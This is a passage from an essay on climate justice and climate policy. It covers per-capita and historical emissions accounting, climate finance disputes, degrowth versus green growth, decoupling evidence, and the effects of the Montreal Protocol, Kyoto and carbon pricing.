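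The reason a country pays also affects what the payment means. If it pays because it caused the harm, the money is compensation, and the recipient can call any shortfall an unpaid debt. If it pays because it is rich, the money is closer to a tax on wealth. American negotiators drew this distinction at the 1992 Rio summit, where they put on record that their country's leading role came from its wealth and expertise and implied no liability. The philosopher Henry Shue similarly distinguishes fault-based from no-fault principles for sharing the costs in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993).

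### Agarwal and Narain's answer to the herdsmen

The best-known statement of the Southern case is *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), a booklet by Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi. The booklet answered the World Resources Institute, a Washington research organisation that had ranked Brazil, China and India among the five largest contributors to warming. According to Garton (1991), in *Greenhouse*, the centre accused the institute and two UN agencies of spreading disinformation.

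Much of the quarrel was about who gets credit for the carbon dioxide that plants and oceans absorb. Suppose two countries have equal populations, one emits 90 tonnes and the other 10, and nature absorbs 50. The institute's method credited countries in proportion to their emissions, so the small emitter would get credit for 5 tonnes and be blamed for 10 percent of the 50 that stayed in the air. Agarwal and Narain gave every person an equal share, so each country would get credit for 25 tonnes. The small emitter would use only 10 of its 25. The large one would exceed its share by 65, using up the 15 tonnes the small one left and causing the entire 50-tonne build-up.

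They also objected to counting all emissions alike. They contrasted the "survival emissions" of the poor, such as methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field, with the "luxury emissions" of the rich. Garton reports that they included emissions from cars in New Delhi among luxury emissions, so the category was not limited to the North. Philosophers now more often call survival emissions *subsistence emissions*, which is Shue's term. An emission counts as a subsistence emission if it comes from meeting a basic need that nobody could reasonably meet by emitting less.

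The category can therefore shrink. *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* explains that the distinction was originally meant to stop carbon markets from pricing people who could afford only fossil fuels out of energy, and that clean energy can now be just as affordable. A village that could get cheap solar power would no longer have a subsistence claim to burn coal, but it would still have one if nobody would lend it the money for the panels.

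Hardin's herdsmen are all alike, as were the ten countries in the free-rider example, but one of Agarwal and Narain's herdsmen has kept fifty cows on the pasture for a century, while his neighbour has one cow and needs the milk. A rule that each must give up a fifth of his herd would leave the first with forty cows, and it treats the two equally only if we ignore how their herds came to differ. On this view, the claim that "we are all herdsmen" makes past overuse the basis for a right to continue it.

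In *Inconvenient Truth, Retold*, Narain recalls her earlier work with Agarwal on restoring India's degraded common lands. In the late 1980s, they learned that people would keep their goats off the land only if they benefited from it themselves. Ostrom, who wanted people to contribute in proportion to what they take, would have agreed that cooperation requires fair shares. An economist who thinks free-riding is the main obstacle could agree too, since countries tend to refuse deals they consider unfair.

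The case for a climate debt does not depend on blaming capitalism. Agarwal and Narain proposed a market in emission permits, though with a very different starting distribution from the usual proposals. Every country would receive permits in proportion to its population, so India could sell its unused share to the United States. Their reasoning also puts former socialist states among the debtors, because Russia has the third-largest total of past emissions. Although many on the left trace the unequal shares to colonial rule and capital's search for cheap resources, people can accept the debt without accepting that explanation.

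### Four emitters, counted several ways

The yearly emissions figures below are projections for 2026 from *Global carbon budget* (2026) by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The per-person figures are the tonnages in HeadTopics' *Globale CO₂-Emissionen sinken um 0,4 Prozent auf 38,2 Gigatonnen* (2026) divided by population.

| | Share of fossil carbon dioxide, 2026 | Tonnes per person, 2026 | Share of fossil carbon dioxide since 1990 | Share of all carbon dioxide since 1850, including land use |
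|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | 8.8 | about 23% | 13% |
| United States | 13% | 14.5 | about 18% | 20% |
| India | 8% | 2.2 | about 5% | about 4% |
| EU | 6% | 5.3 | about 11% | about 12% |

The American and Chinese shares in the last column are based on totals since 1850 of 542 and 336 billion tonnes, from *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026). The world total is the 2,607 billion tonnes up to 2024 reported in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024), plus about 43 billion for 2025.

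Countries can usually find a measure of emissions that favors them. An American senator will point to China's 32 percent share, a Chinese negotiator to American emissions since 1850, and an Indian negotiator to almost any per-person figure. The start date alone determines which country has emitted the most, since the United States leads counting from 1850 and China leads counting from 1990.

Dividing the totals since 1850 by today's populations widens the gaps again. The United States has emitted about 1,570 tonnes per current resident, the EU about 680, China about 240 and India under 70. This calculation favours countries whose populations have grown, as India's has, because it spreads old emissions over people born later. Climate Change Tracker's *China's Historic Contribution to Global Warming (1850-2024)* avoids the problem by averaging over the people alive in each year, which gives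 China 4.2 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person per year.

Including deforestation matters most for countries outside the table. Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?*, which covers emissions through 2021, ranks Brazil and Indonesia among the top five historical emitters because it counts deforestation. Including methane and other gases barely changes the yearly shares. With these gases included, Gratton (2026), in *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025*, reports 29.5 percent for China, 11.1 percent for the United States and 8.3 percent for India.

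Counting emissions by consumption, as a carbon footprint does, lowers China's yearly total by roughly a tenth, because people elsewhere buy much of what its factories make. It raises the American total by about a tenth and the EU's by around a fifth. The EU's total then nearly equals India's, but China still emits the most overall and the United States the most per person. Outsourced production explains only part of the fall in Europe's emissions.

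Dividing the remaining carbon budget equally would leave everyone with little. CSIRO estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 18 tonnes per person, and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At current rates, an average American would use up that share in fifteen months, an average Chinese person in two years and an average Indian in eight. Equal shares could still have given poor countries room to grow on fossil fuels when Agarwal and Narain wrote, but a fair settlement today has to consist mostly of money and technology.

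### From Kyoto's lists to self-set pledges

The Kyoto Protocol applied the principle by setting emissions targets for the countries in Annex I of the convention, including Russia and Ukraine, and none for the rest, from Chad to Singapore. The US Senate had already rejected this division in the Byrd–Hagel resolution.

Many in the South were also dissatisfied with the lists. India Environment Portal's *Sharing the air* criticises Kyoto for letting rich countries meet their targets with few cuts at home and for ignoring developing countries' rights to the atmosphere. Kyoto set its targets as percentages of 1990 emissions, so the countries that had emitted most kept the largest allowances. The American target, 7 percent below 1990, would have allowed about 19 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each person then living in the United States, while the average Indian emitted less than one tonne.

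The Paris Agreement kept the principle but dropped the lists of countries, and added that the principle should apply "in the light of different national circumstances". Letting each country write its own pledge brought in China and India, which would not have accepted targets set by others, but it also means that nobody assesses whether the pledges are fair. Article 9 still divides countries more sharply, requiring developed countries to provide money and letting others do so voluntarily.

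### The dispute over money

In 2009, rich countries promised 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to warming. They reached that figure in 2022, and most of the public money came as loans. Negotiations over a successor ended at COP29 in Baku in November 2024. Evans and Viisainen describe how negotiators there invoked historical responsibility in arguing over who should pay and how much. Developing countries wanted 1.3 trillion dollars a year. The agreed goal was at least 300 billion a year by 2035 from public and private sources, with developed countries "taking the lead", and a call for everyone to work towards 1.3 trillion. India's delegate called the result an optical illusion. Rich countries had wanted China and the Gulf states to share the obligation, but contributions from those states remain voluntary.

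*Loss and damage* means harm that people can no longer prevent or adapt to, such as an island lost to the sea. Payment for it comes closest to compensation, which is why rich countries resisted it for three decades. They accepted a reference to loss and damage in the Paris Agreement but added a decision that the reference gave no basis for liability. Governments agreed to create a fund in 2022 and opened it in 2023, with voluntary contributions. By late 2025 they had pledged less than 1 billion dollars. A year later, according to Hürriyet Daily News, 119 developing countries had submitted 176 requests for about 2.8 billion dollars. Even meeting every request would cover only a tiny share of the damage estimated in the previous section.

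In July 2025, the International Court of Justice strengthened the legal case for basing states' responsibility on their contribution to climate change. Its advisory opinion, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu, concluded unanimously that states have a duty under both customary law and the climate treaties to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court held that governments do not have full discretion over their pledges under the Paris Agreement, and that a state in breach may owe reparation if a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage can be shown. It treated differentiated responsibility as a guide to how much each state must do, and said that a country's status as developed or developing can change.

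The opinion is not binding, and the judges did not say which states are in breach or how to divide the costs. A claimant would have to show a breach, so the opinion doesn't make a country liable just for having emitted a lot. But a duty under customary law applies even to states outside the treaties. Evans reports that the United States announced plans in January 2026 to leave the convention, but it would still have this duty.

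At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, a dispute over fossil fuels prevented an overall text, and countries also continued to argue over money. They agreed on rules for a work programme on finance for 2027 and 2028, which covers what developed countries owe under Article 9, and gave the Adaptation Fund a new board on which developing countries keep their majority. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries would have accepted the failed text even though it was weak on finance and on a promise to triple money for adaptation. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for Southern countries, and rely partly on unnamed negotiators. But Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, also describes widening rifts over finance, equity and historical responsibility.

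Developing countries also complained about the EU's border charge on carbon. An Indian steelmaker pays the same for each tonne of carbon dioxide as a Korean one, so the charge makes no allowance for past emissions or poverty. Under Article 3 of the 1992 convention, climate measures should not become "a disguised restriction on international trade". The EU could meet much of the objection by sending the revenue to the poorer exporters, while still keeping the charge's protection for its own steelmakers.

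### Objections to charging for the past

A common objection to the contribution ground is that most people who burned coal in 1850 could not have known that it would warm the planet. Their ignorance excuses them from blame, but it doesn't clearly settle who should bear the cost. Someone who takes another guest's coat home by mistake isn't a thief, but she has to return it when she finds out. The objection also doesn't apply to most emissions, since more than half of all fossil carbon dioxide dates from 1990 or later. Even counting only from then, the United States has emitted about three times as much as China per current resident.

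The early emitters are also dead, and it seems unfair to charge a young German for what a stranger did in 1900. One reply is that states outlive their citizens and remain bound by old debts and treaties. A government bond doesn't lapse when the politicians who issued it die. Another reply is that the young German has inherited railways, universities and savings that coal helped to pay for. But people in poor countries also benefit from vaccines and machines that industrial economies developed, and a poor German may have inherited very little. Someone who finds both replies weak can instead base responsibility on capacity, which doesn't depend on the past.

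China's growth is a stronger objection to the convention's 1992 lists of developed and developing countries than to the principle of differentiated responsibilities. China's emissions per person now exceed the EU's, as does its total since 1850, yet the convention still classes it as a developing country. China can fairly answer that its total per resident is about a third of the EU's, and that it burned much of its coal while its people were poor. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture. The hiker did nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the furniture once he can afford it. Similarly, a country might later owe something for emissions it was entitled to make. Judged by past emissions and ability to pay, China should do more than was expected of it in 1992, but India should do little more, because it is low on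 every measure except its yearly total.

National averages also hide rich people in poor countries. Planet Politics' *Resisting the cynical politics of climate negotiations* accepts India's complaint against the North but treats justice within countries as just as pressing, because more than a quarter of Indians lack secure food, clean water or reliable energy. A government may cite their poverty in negotiations and still do little to relieve it. Under Agarwal and Narain's distinction between survival and luxury emissions, a Delhi businessman's cars count as luxuries just as a Texan's do, but a treaty between states cannot directly charge him for their emissions.

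In 2009 Shoibal Chakravarty and colleagues proposed a way round this. Their method would set one worldwide limit on personal emissions and make each country responsible for its residents' emissions above that limit. A country with many poor people and a few thousand rich ones would then get a small target instead of none. The method needs good data on who emits what, which many countries lack, and each government would still decide whether the rich or the poor pay to meet the target.

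## Degrowth, green growth and ecomodernism as remedies

Equal shares of the remaining carbon budget would leave rich countries with very little. Even under a much looser limit, they would have to cut emissions far faster than they do now. People disagree about whether they can do so while their economies grow. Supporters of *green growth* think they can, if clean technology replaces dirty technology quickly enough. *Ecomodernists* agree, but rely on cities, intensive farming and dense sources of energy such as nuclear power. Supporters of *degrowth* think rich countries must also produce and consume less.

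### What each remedy would change

| | Output | Technology | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green growth | Keeps growing | Renewables, electric cars, greater efficiency | Mostly stays as it is |
| Ecomodernism | Keeps growing, above all in poor countries | Nuclear power, advanced solar, high-yield farms | Open, with a strong role for the state |
| Degrowth | Shrinks in wasteful sectors of rich countries | Renewables and efficiency, with less demand to meet | Disputed, from regulated markets to common ownership |

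In *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) describe degrowth as a planned, democratic transformation that would drastically reduce environmental damage and inequality. They expect GDP to fall as a result, but that isn't the aim. In a recession, people lose their jobs in whatever industries lose customers. A degrowth government would choose what to shrink, such as private jets and SUVs, while expanding buses and hospitals and sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours. The economist Daniel Susskind has asked whether this amounts to "a recession with a human face". The ecological economist Timothée Parrique (2025) rejects that charge in *A response to Daniel Susskind*. Nobody knows how well a government could keep bankruptcies from spreading beyond the industries it wanted to shrink, because none has tried.

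The best-known statement of ecomodernism is *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (Breakthrough Institute, 2015), by 18 scholars and campaigners. They argued that people do most harm to nature where they depend on it directly, as when villagers cut down a forest for firewood, and that city dwellers who use nuclear power and eat food from high-yield farms need less land, which leaves more for wildlife. They doubted that most renewables could power a growing world, except better solar cells with cheap storage, and thought nuclear power would have to become cheaper too. Solar panels and batteries have since become much cheaper, while new reactors in Europe and the United States have mostly been late and over budget.

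None of the three remedies follows strictly from one diagnosis. The ecomodernists refuse to equate modernisation with capitalism, and some socialists share their enthusiasm for technology. Leigh Phillips, for example, defends nuclear power and growth, but wants democratic planning to direct them. Degrowth is the most openly anti-capitalist of the three, yet many of its supporters would keep markets. In *A comparative review of de- and post-growth modeling studies*, Lauer, Capellán-Pérez and Wergles examined 75 attempts to model an economy without growth. Most didn't question whether such an economy was compatible with capitalism, and carbon taxes were among the policies they modelled most often. Someone who blames free-riding between countries could favour any of the three, although degrowth would make the free-rider problem harder to solve if it cost a country more than other ways of cutting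 emissions.

### The Kaya identity

The Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, splits emissions into four factors:

carbon dioxide = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

The first two factors multiply to give total output, and the last two give *carbon intensity*, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output. Degrowth would lower both output per person and carbon intensity, while green growth and ecomodernism rely only on lowering carbon intensity.

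Suppose population and output per person each grow by 1 percent a year, energy per unit of output falls by 2 percent, and carbon dioxide per unit of energy falls by 1 percent. Output then grows by about 2 percent a year, and carbon dioxide per unit of output falls by about 3 percent. Each year's emissions are 1.02 × 0.97 = 0.989 times the previous year's, a fall of about 1.1 percent. At that rate, emissions would take 65 years to halve.

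To halve emissions in ten years, a country must cut them by about 6.7 percent a year. How fast its carbon intensity must fall depends on its growth:

| Change in output per year | Required fall in carbon intensity per year |
|---|---|
| +2% | 8.5% |
| 0 | 6.7% |
| −2% | 4.8% |
| −3.8% | 3.0% |

Giving up 2 percent growth therefore helps, but the country would still have to lower its intensity more than twice as fast as in the example. If intensity kept falling by only 3 percent a year, output would have to shrink by about a third over the decade.

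We can't determine the best remedy from the arithmetic, because the factors affect one another. A country that flies less and employs more nurses lowers its carbon intensity as well as its emissions, since spending a dollar on flights produces far more carbon dioxide than spending it on nursing. It also needs fewer wind turbines to replace its fossil fuels. An ecomodernist can reply that a growing economy replaces old equipment sooner and can better afford research.

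### Which countries have cut emissions while growing

Decoupling is *relative* when output grows faster than emissions and *absolute* when output grows while emissions fall. Parrique (2022), in *Decoupling in the IPCC AR6 WGIII*, quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as accepting that decoupling is feasible for individual countries but calling it controversial whether the whole world can decouple absolutely. A country can seem to decouple by importing steel it used to make, so a fairer test counts the emissions from producing what the country consumes, wherever it was made.

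*10 Years Post-Paris* (ECIU, 2025), from the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British non-profit, covers 113 countries. The number with absolute decoupling rose from 32 in the decade before the Paris Agreement to 43 since, according to National Sustainability News' *Global economy decouples emissions from growth*. Another 40 have achieved only relative decoupling. Newspapers emphasised the finding that countries with 92 percent of world GDP had decoupled, but that figure includes both kinds, so emissions may still be rising in many of those countries. Euronews (2025) lists Norway, Switzerland and the UK among the countries with the largest proportional cuts. Italy, Greece and Portugal had improved, while Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had regressed.

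Smeeton's *Paris Agreement at ten* reports that global output has grown by almost 28 percent since 2015, while emissions have risen by 0.32 percent a year. It also gives the total rise in emissions as 1.17 percent, which doesn't match the annual rate. On either figure, the world's carbon intensity fell by a little over 2 percent a year. If growth continued at the same pace, halving emissions in ten years would require carbon intensity to fall by about 9 percent a year. The latest Global Carbon Budget projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz makes that year a poor guide to the trend.

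GDP can also exaggerate decoupling. Multinational companies book profits in Ireland that have little to do with what its people produce, which makes its economy seem to grow faster. Parrique, in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that used a measure of income excluding most of those profits. The study found that Ireland had decoupled at times between 1995 and 2023 but never in a sustained way, and that its emissions were about the same in 2023 as in 1995.

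Carbon dioxide is also easier to decouple from growth than most environmental damage, because clean energy can replace fossil fuels. Kallis and colleagues report that no country has kept cutting its total use of materials for long while its economy grew, once researchers count the materials in imports. Material use matters for forests and wildlife even if emissions fall to zero.

### Is decoupling fast enough?

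*Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) covers 36 high-income countries from 2013 to 2019, a period that avoids both the financial crisis and the pandemic. Eleven of them cut their consumption-based emissions while GDP rose every year: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Their cuts averaged 1.6 percent a year and ranged from 0.8 to 4.0 percent.

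To test whether this was fast enough, they gave each country a share of the world's remaining carbon budget in proportion to its population and calculated how quickly it would have to cut emissions to stay within it. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the eleven countries would have needed cuts averaging 30 percent a year by 2025. At the rates they had achieved, the countries would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95 percent and would emit 27 times their shares. Vogel and Hickel conclude that these countries have not achieved green growth and very probably never will.

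Growth explains little of the gap between the emissions cuts the UK made and those it needed to keep to its share. The UK's carbon intensity fell by 5.3 percent a year, but its emissions fell by only 3.1 percent a year because the economy grew. With the same fall in intensity and no growth, emissions would have fallen by 5.3 percent a year, while the UK needed cuts of 16 percent a year by 2025. Such targets are hard to meet mostly because the shares are so small, and few policies of any kind could meet them. Vogel and Hickel themselves say that countries with very high emissions per person might overshoot even with ambitious reductions in demand.

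Their results for 1.7°C are a more useful test of growth. To meet that target, the UK would have had to double its rate of cuts by 2025 and triple it by 2030. On average, the eleven countries would have had to cut emissions more than eight times as fast by 2025, so most of them would still have been far off course.

Another objection is that past rates reflect past policies. Few people drove electric cars in 2013, and most governments charged little or nothing for carbon. The blog Angry Bear describes a similar dispute among left and centre-left economists. Some inferred from historical data that sufficient cuts were incompatible with growth, and Michael Grubb wrote a rebuttal. Vogel and Hickel accept that decoupling can accelerate, but point out that the supply of factories, skilled workers and materials limits how quickly a country can replace its power stations and cars. The British research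 centre CUSP replied to the ECIU report with *Can we really have green growth?*, which welcomes the trend but calls it too slow.

### The quarrel over degrowth research

Savin and van den Bergh, in *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), examined 561 academic publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title. They found that 31 analysed quantitative data, 23 analysed interviews or other qualitative data, and 17 used formal models. They called the rest, almost 90 percent, opinions rather than analysis. They also criticised the evidence in many of the studies that did include analysis. One covered an ecovillage in Missouri with about 30 residents, another covered two remote Greek islands, and several used a dozen interviews or fewer.

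Kallis called the review "a bad-faith hit piece". In a longer reply, *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, Parrique (2024) objects mainly to how the two chose the publications. They left out a 2020 modelling study by D'Alessandro and colleagues because its title doesn't include "degrowth", a word the study uses 32 times in seven pages. The degrowth researcher Julia Steinberger said that only two of her project's 33 papers would have qualified, though about half contained data analysis or modelling. Parrique also argues that theory isn't the same as opinion, since by Savin and van den Bergh's definition Keynes's *General Theory* might count as mere opinion.

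The criticism of the selection is strong. Lauer and colleagues searched for the terms anywhere in a text, not only in titles, and found 75 modelling studies, 55 of them peer-reviewed articles. But a wider search also brings in more essays, so it doesn't show that the share of rigorous work is higher. Calling all conceptual work opinion was unfair, but Parrique's reply does little to defend the smallest case studies. He says nobody claims that the Greek islands are representative, but if so, we can't learn much from them about how Germany could manage without growth.

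The models are more relevant to that question, but their results are mixed. D'Alessandro and colleagues found that degrowth could reduce inequality but increase the public deficit. Vogel and Hickel cite a scenario in which 30 European countries cut their energy demand by 55 percent by 2050, about half of it through measures such as smaller homes and less travel. Oberholzer's model suggests that shorter working hours could threaten economic stability.

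*A broader landscape of post-growth pathways*, a 2026 review, still finds such modelling limited in scope and variety. The modelling is especially weak on politics. Vastenaekels (2026), in *Degrowth futures as power struggles*, points out that the scenarios seldom examine how degrowth would come about despite resistance from capital. If the distributive diagnosis is right, most plans would fail because of that resistance.

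### What governments have adopted

Green growth is by far the most popular of these remedies with governments. Hickel (2020) notes in *Is Green Growth Possible?* that the UN's Sustainable Development Goals assume it is possible. The European Union launched its Green Deal in 2019 as a growth strategy, and nearly all the major scenarios for limiting warming assume that rich economies keep growing. Green growth is popular because it lets finance ministers promise lower emissions without asking voters to give anything up.

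Governments have taken up parts of ecomodernism. The manifesto criticised Germany, Japan and California for shutting nuclear plants. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but Japan has restarted some of its reactors and California has postponed the closure of its last plant. At the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, more than twenty countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Worries about gas supplies and power cuts probably did more than the manifesto to revive support for nuclear power.

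No national government has adopted degrowth as its goal. In *Assessing degrowth*, Savin and van den Bergh mention two conferences on the subject at the European Parliament. Some governments have passed measures that degrowth supporters favour, usually without calling them degrowth. The EU has expanded consumers' rights to have products repaired. France has banned some domestic flights where a train takes less than two and a half hours, though the ban covers only a few routes.

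### Why degrowth divides the left

The geographer Matthew Huber and the anthropologist Jason Hickel both blame capitalism for climate change and want more public control of energy, but they disagree about whether the left should campaign for degrowth. Huber, who wants to build climate politics around unions, thinks workers whose wages have barely risen for decades will not support a programme that asks them to live with less. To him, degrowth reflects educated professionals' worries about their own consumption. He would rather promise workers cheap, clean electricity from a public company.

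Hickel answers that most workers would gain. He and Vogel propose a public job guarantee, shorter hours, living wages and good public services for everyone, along with wealth taxes and a cap on the highest incomes. But a worker who builds SUVs would have to give up her job for one that a future government promises. Fewer people would face that risk under Huber's plan, though gas and coal workers still would.

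There is little evidence on how many people either plan could win over. Savin and van den Bergh found only a few studies of public support for degrowth, and most of them concluded that it was politically infeasible. They also cite a 2023 survey by King and colleagues, in which degrowth and post-growth were more popular among scientists in rich countries, especially in Europe, than among scientists elsewhere.

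Huber and Hickel also disagree about speed. Rich countries could meet their climate targets without producing less if a public electricity company could build clean power fast enough. Otherwise, Huber's plan would miss those targets too, however popular it was. The two disagree less about poor countries, where Vogel and Hickel expect production to rise until everyone has a decent standard of living.

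Van den Bergh rejects both growth and degrowth as goals. Under what he calls "agrowth", a government would ignore GDP, adopt strict climate policies and accept whatever growth or decline resulted. Supporters of growth and supporters of degrowth could then vote for the same carbon tax. But governments rely on growth to pay pensions and service their debts, so they would find it hard to ignore GDP when it fell.

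## What treaties and carbon prices achieved

The two main remedies that economists draw from the collective-action diagnosis are a binding treaty and a carbon tax, which supporters of growth and of degrowth could both vote for. Governments have tried both remedies for more than thirty years, long enough for researchers to estimate how much these policies reduced emissions. It is harder to tell whether the diagnosis led governments to act or only describes what they did for other reasons.

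### The treaty that ended CFCs

Until the late 1980s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade, and they later agreed to stop using them altogether. Every country has ratified the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers.

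Several things made cutting CFCs easier than cutting carbon dioxide. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with Du Pont alone making about a quarter, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. Treaty members had to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from non-members. From 1990, rich countries also paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did.

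Settled science helped bring about the Montreal Protocol less than people tend to remember. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, but an international panel did not confirm that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole until March 1988.

Barrett's claim that rich countries would have banned CFCs anyway rests partly on American figures from the time. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of about 3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about 1.4 trillion. These figures depend on the value the agency put on a life, but even if that value was ten times too high, the United States had no reason to free-ride.

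The collective-action diagnosis therefore explains the American decision poorly. It works much better for countries that made few CFCs and wanted cheap refrigerators. It also influenced the treaty, because negotiators wrote the trade ban to stop those countries from free-riding. South Korea first expanded its own production, then joined in 1992, apparently because the ban threatened its exports. Distributive conflict partly explains Du Pont's position. The company endorsed international limits in 1986, when it already expected American limits, and a worldwide rule would also bind its foreign rivals.

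Climate negotiators copied the structure of the ozone agreements, with a general convention first and then a protocol that set targets for rich countries, but they faced different conditions. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and Kyoto had neither a trade ban nor companies like Du Pont waiting to sell a replacement. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2007 Guus Velders and colleagues estimated that by 2010 the ozone treaty would have reduced yearly emissions by five to six times as much as Kyoto's targets required.

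### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol is the clearest case of the diagnosis leading to a policy. Green (2023) recounts in *Global Climate Policy Beyond the Paris Agreement* how the prevailing view of climate change as "the mother of all collective-action problems" made international agreement on emissions cuts seem essential. The protocol set industrialised countries a target of cutting emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012.

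Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol to the end met their targets. But much of this success came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which left Russia and its neighbours far below their limits before the treaty existed. Nine countries emitted more than their targets allowed and bought credits to cover the difference.

To isolate the Kyoto Protocol's effect, researchers have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without it. Governments that wanted to cut emissions were also more likely to ratify, so Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) predicted ratification from whether a country had joined the International Criminal Court, which reflects a willingness to join treaties but does not itself affect emissions. They concluded that Kyoto lowered emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 percent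 but left their carbon footprints unchanged, because they imported more goods made with fossil fuels elsewhere. Nada Maamoun (2019) compared each country with a weighted mix of countries without targets and also found a reduction of about 7 percent. With a similar method, Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found very little effect in the major emitters. Kyoto therefore seems likely to have reduced domestic emissions modestly, but its effect on world emissions may have been close to zero.

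The market in credits may even have raised emissions. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones. Green calls it the "glue" of the deal, since rich countries got cheaper compliance and poorer ones got investment. Suppose Austria buys a credit for a tonne of carbon dioxide supposedly avoided by an Indian wind farm. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, Austria can emit an extra tonne without a matching cut in India. According to a 2016 study for the European Commission, 85 percent of the projects it covered were unlikely to have delivered additional cuts as large as claimed.

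The Paris Agreement let each country write its own pledge, and almost all joined, so researchers have no group of non-members to compare them with. Policies in force in 2015 pointed to warming of 3 to 3.5°C by the end of the century; recent estimates are about 2.8°C. The pledges may explain some of that improvement, but solar panels would probably have become cheaper without them. Green thinks the agreement's main effect has been to keep the UN process legitimate.

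### What carbon prices have done

The economist Arthur Pigou made the case for taxing pollution in 1920, before climate politics existed. His argument requires only that pollution harms people other than the polluter, whether or not countries free-ride on one another. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 and Sweden in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. The collective-action diagnosis cannot have caused those taxes, and under its strong version, small countries should have waited for others to act.

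Kyoto helped bring about the EU's emissions market, which opened in 2005 and gave governments a way to meet their targets. The EU limits total emissions from power stations, factories and some flights, and companies trade permits to emit within that limit. The European Commission had proposed a tax in 1992, but the proposal failed because EU tax laws need every member's consent, whereas a market needed only a qualified majority.

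The World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and trading schemes in its 2025 report. They covered about 28 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of about 19 dollars a tonne. Averaged over all emissions, the price was little more than 5 dollars a tonne, whereas the lowest price Nordhaus modelled for his climate club was 12.5 dollars. At 19 dollars a tonne, the roughly 15 billion tonnes covered would have raised about 280 billion dollars, but governments collected a little over 100 billion, largely because they gave many permits away.

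Researchers have measured the European market's effect in two main ways. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) used industries outside the market to estimate what the covered industries would have emitted without it. They estimated that the market cut emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU's total, although permits were cheap for most of that period. The estimate would be wrong if the financial crisis affected the two groups of industries differently. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2018) compared individual plants in four countries with similar plants too small for the market to cover. They found that the market cut the covered plants' emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, with no sign of lost jobs or profits.

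Green describes the wider evidence as mixed, and her 2021 review found that carbon pricing typically cuts emissions by between zero and 2 percent a year. A statistical review of 21 schemes by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) found reductions of 5 to 21 percent. These results are closer than they look, because 1 percent a year adds up to almost 10 percent in a decade. That is far too slow to halve emissions in ten years, so carbon prices at these levels help but cannot deliver most of the cuts needed. Most of the studies cover years when prices were low. A European permit cost almost nothing in 2007, but more than 80 euros at times in 2022 and 2023.

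### The EU's charge at the border

The EU began applying its carbon border charge in January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. The charge covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for permits, minus any carbon price the maker has already paid at home.

The deduction gives other governments a reason to set their own carbon price. Suppose making a tonne of steel in India emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a European permit costs 75 euros per tonne emitted. Once the charge applies in full, in 2034, the importer would owe the EU 150 euros. If India charged its steelmakers 20 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, the Indian government would collect 40 euros and the EU 110, and the total would still be 150.

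Some exporters have responded as the designers hoped. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market. India is building one too, despite its objections to the charge. China's market expanded to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though Chinese officials had planned that for years. Russia complained about the charge to the World Trade Organization in May 2025. The United Kingdom plans a similar charge from 2027.

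The EU publicly justified the charge by citing fear of leakage, which is a collective-action worry. But the charge also protected the EU's steelmakers as they lost their free permits. Both diagnoses therefore describe it well, and little in its design shows which mattered more.

### Firms that gained and drivers who paid

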